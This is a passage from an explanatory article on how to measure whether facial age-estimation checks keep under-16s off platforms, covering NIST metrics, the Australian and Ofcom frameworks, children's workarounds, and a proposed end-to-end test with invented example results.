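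A platform also can't work out from the average error how many children will pass. Suppose two models are both wrong by exactly two years for every fifteen-year-old. One always estimates 13 and blocks them all at an age limit of 16, while the other estimates 13 for half of them and 17 for the rest, so it lets half of them through.

NIST also calculates a more useful measure, the share of people of one age whom the software puts at or above another age. Its "Challenge 25" test measures the share of 14- to 17-year-olds whom the software takes for 25 or over. In the first results, from May 2024, the rates ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% on immigration photographs, according to Biometric Update. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7%, with a margin of error of one percentage point.

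That helps a shop that sells alcohol, which can ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. But a social media platform with a minimum age of 16 can't use the same margin without sending most of its teenage users to another check. A hypothetical model shows the difficulty. If its estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years, its average absolute error is 1.6 years, smaller than any in the table above.

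| Exact age | Estimated at 16 or over | Estimated at 19 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7% | 0.1% |
| 14 | 16% | 0.6% |
| 15 | 31% | 2% |
| 16 | 50% | 7% |
| 18 | 84% | 31% |
| 20 | 98% | 69% |

With the threshold at 16, nearly a third of fifteen-year-olds pass. Raising it to 19 keeps out almost all fifteen-year-olds, but 93% of sixteen-year-olds and 31% of twenty-year-olds then have to prove their age another way.

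Hanaoka and colleagues did not let anyone present their face again after a failure, and they did not measure the effect of disguises, cosmetics or other presentation attacks. Their results therefore describe a first attempt by a person who isn't trying to fool the software.

### Trials of suppliers' products

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested the steps of remote identity checks separately in its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration. Suppliers submitted products that detect forged identity documents, match a selfie to the photo on a document, or detect presentation attacks.

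Testing each step separately helps suppliers find faults, but a bank can't multiply the results to work out how many fraudsters will pass the whole check. Three steps that each stop 90% of fraudsters will let through one in a thousand if the steps' errors are unrelated, but one in ten if the same fraudsters get past every step. Similarly, if each step refuses 5% of honest customers, the bank could lose anywhere from 5% of them, if the same people fail every step, to 15%, if different people fail each one.

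Australia's government sponsored an independent Age Assurance Technology Trial before its social media ban for under-16s began. The trial evaluated 48 providers and found that age checks can be private, robust and effective, according to the industry group AVPA. The regulator eSafety drew on the trial when writing its guidance for platforms, and later found that some platforms let children repeat a scan until they passed. Both findings can be true because suppliers build the technology, but platforms decide how many times a child may use it.

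A platform can't choose a product from a general finding about 48 providers. It needs each product's pass rates at a threshold of 16, with separate rates for 14- and 15-year-olds. In the invented model above, 31% of 15-year-olds pass, but the average over children aged 8 to 15, with equal numbers at each age, would be only 7%.

### Ofcom's four criteria

Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, uses four criteria to judge whether an age check is "highly effective":

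- **Technical accuracy:** how well the method determines age in laboratory tests
- **Robustness:** how well it does so in real conditions
- **Reliability:** whether its results are reproducible and rest on trustworthy evidence
- **Fairness:** whether it avoids or minimises bias between groups.

Under the robustness criterion, Ofcom expects providers to test a method in several environments. They must also act against tricks that are easily accessible to children and that children could reasonably be expected to try. This sensibly gives priority to simple tricks, such as using an eyebrow pencil, showing a parent's photograph or having an older brother take the check. A custom-made silicone mask probably doesn't qualify, so a certificate for resisting expensive masks isn't enough to show that a product meets the criterion. Retrying arguably does qualify when the retry limit is generous, since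 a child only has to press the button again.

Ofcom sets no numerical pass mark for any of the four criteria. This lets providers adapt their tests to their own service, but it also means that two providers can claim robustness based on very different evidence.

### Do drawn-on moustaches show a flaw in the technology?

AVPA, an industry group, argues that reports of children fooling age checks with drawn-on facial hair show poor deployment, not a fundamental weakness in age estimation. It says that neither a drawn moustache nor a cartoon character should fool a credible liveness check, and that a product fooled by either would not pass certification. It also points out that the moustache stories in the Internet Matters research came only from focus groups, so they don't show how common the trick is.

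The argument is convincing for cartoon characters. A video-game face on a screen is an ordinary presentation attack, and several of the detectors that Ngan and colleagues tested caught every screen and photograph when the edges were visible. A platform that accepts such a face probably has a poor detector or none. AVPA is also right that many children avoid the technology altogether. In the same research, 9% had used somebody else's login and 8% somebody else's device, and 17% of parents had actively helped a child get past a check.

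Liveness detection is much weaker against drawn-on moustaches, because a child with pencil on his lip is still a live person. The mistake comes from the age model, as in the tests by Sarridis and colleagues. A retry limit would not prevent a pass on the first attempt. A detector could learn to look for makeup, but it would also flag many women who wear it every day.

Certification doesn't prove that a product resists the trick either. A presentation test covers only the kinds of attack that the laboratory tried, so a product could pass after being tested with photographs and masks but not with eyebrow pencil. NIST's age tests exclude cosmetics, and Sarridis and colleagues didn't test commercial products. Good products may well resist the trick, but the public evidence doesn't yet show it.

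Who has to fix the problem depends on its cause. A platform can lower its own retry limit or add a liveness check, but only the supplier can repair an age model that treats pencil marks as a beard. AVPA's members could test for this fault fairly cheaply by drawing moustaches on a few hundred volunteers of known age and publishing how many passed with and without the moustaches.

### Testing the whole journey

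The most direct way to find out whether people can fool a service is to ask them to try. For an age check with a limit of 16, a test might run like this:

1. The operator sets up a copy of the live service, with the same app, retry limit, reporting process and fallback, but without real accounts at the end.
2. Researchers recruit 300 children aged 13 to 15, with their parents' consent, and 200 people aged 16 or 17. None of them has technical training.
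3. Each child has 30 minutes to get in by any method, using their own phone and whatever they would have at home. They earn a bonus if they succeed, because an unmotivated tester makes a system look strong.
4. The older participants use the service honestly for the same length of time.
5. Researchers record every attempt, what the person tried and how long it took.

They then count people instead of attempts. Here are some invented results:

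| Exact age group | Children | In on the first try | In within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 100 | 4 | 11 |
| 14 | 100 | 9 | 24 |
| 15 | 100 | 21 | 47 |

Counting only first attempts, 34 of the 300 children got in, but the product eventually let in 82. Suppose that 20 of the other 48 repeated the scan, 12 used an older relative's face, nine used makeup and seven had an adult vouch for them through the fallback. A model that ignored makeup would then have kept out at most nine of them. A lower retry limit would probably keep out more, and would cost the supplier nothing.

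Results from the honest group show how much a stricter rule would hurt legitimate users. For example, 30 of the 200 older participants might fail their first scan, and eight might still be locked out after half an hour. Before lowering the retry limit, the operator can check how many of the 30 needed more than one retry.

Children have far more than half an hour at home, so researchers should also plot the number of successes against time. If children are still getting in during the last five minutes, 82 is a minimum. The result also depends on what the children happened to know. In a second round, researchers can give new participants the most successful trick from the first, to imitate what happens after a trick spreads at school.

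Non-experts are unlikely to discover an injection attack, so a specialist can look for one separately and, if she finds it, try to package it as a simple app. If untrained participants can use the app, the operator should assume that ordinary users can carry out injection attacks, because thousands of people could download an app that only one person needed the skill to create.

Comparing results across demographic groups takes more people than operators might expect. Suppose 10 of 50 boys and 5 of 50 girls get past the system. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its standard error is 7, so it could easily be due to chance. With 200 in each group and the same rates, the standard error would be 3.5, and the difference would be hard to attribute to chance. Operators also can't rely on another product's results. When Ngan and colleagues compared how often attack detectors wrongly flagged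 honest people of different races and sexes, the pattern varied between detectors, and no single group consistently fared worst.

The test also goes out of date. ISO/IEC warns that even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements of attack detection useless, and app developers release updates every few weeks. An operator could repeat a smaller test with 50 people whenever the supplier's model or the retry rule changes. This would quickly reveal an update that let in half of them, but it wouldn't prove that the check is strong, because even if nobody got in, the true success rate for attackers could still be as high as 6%.
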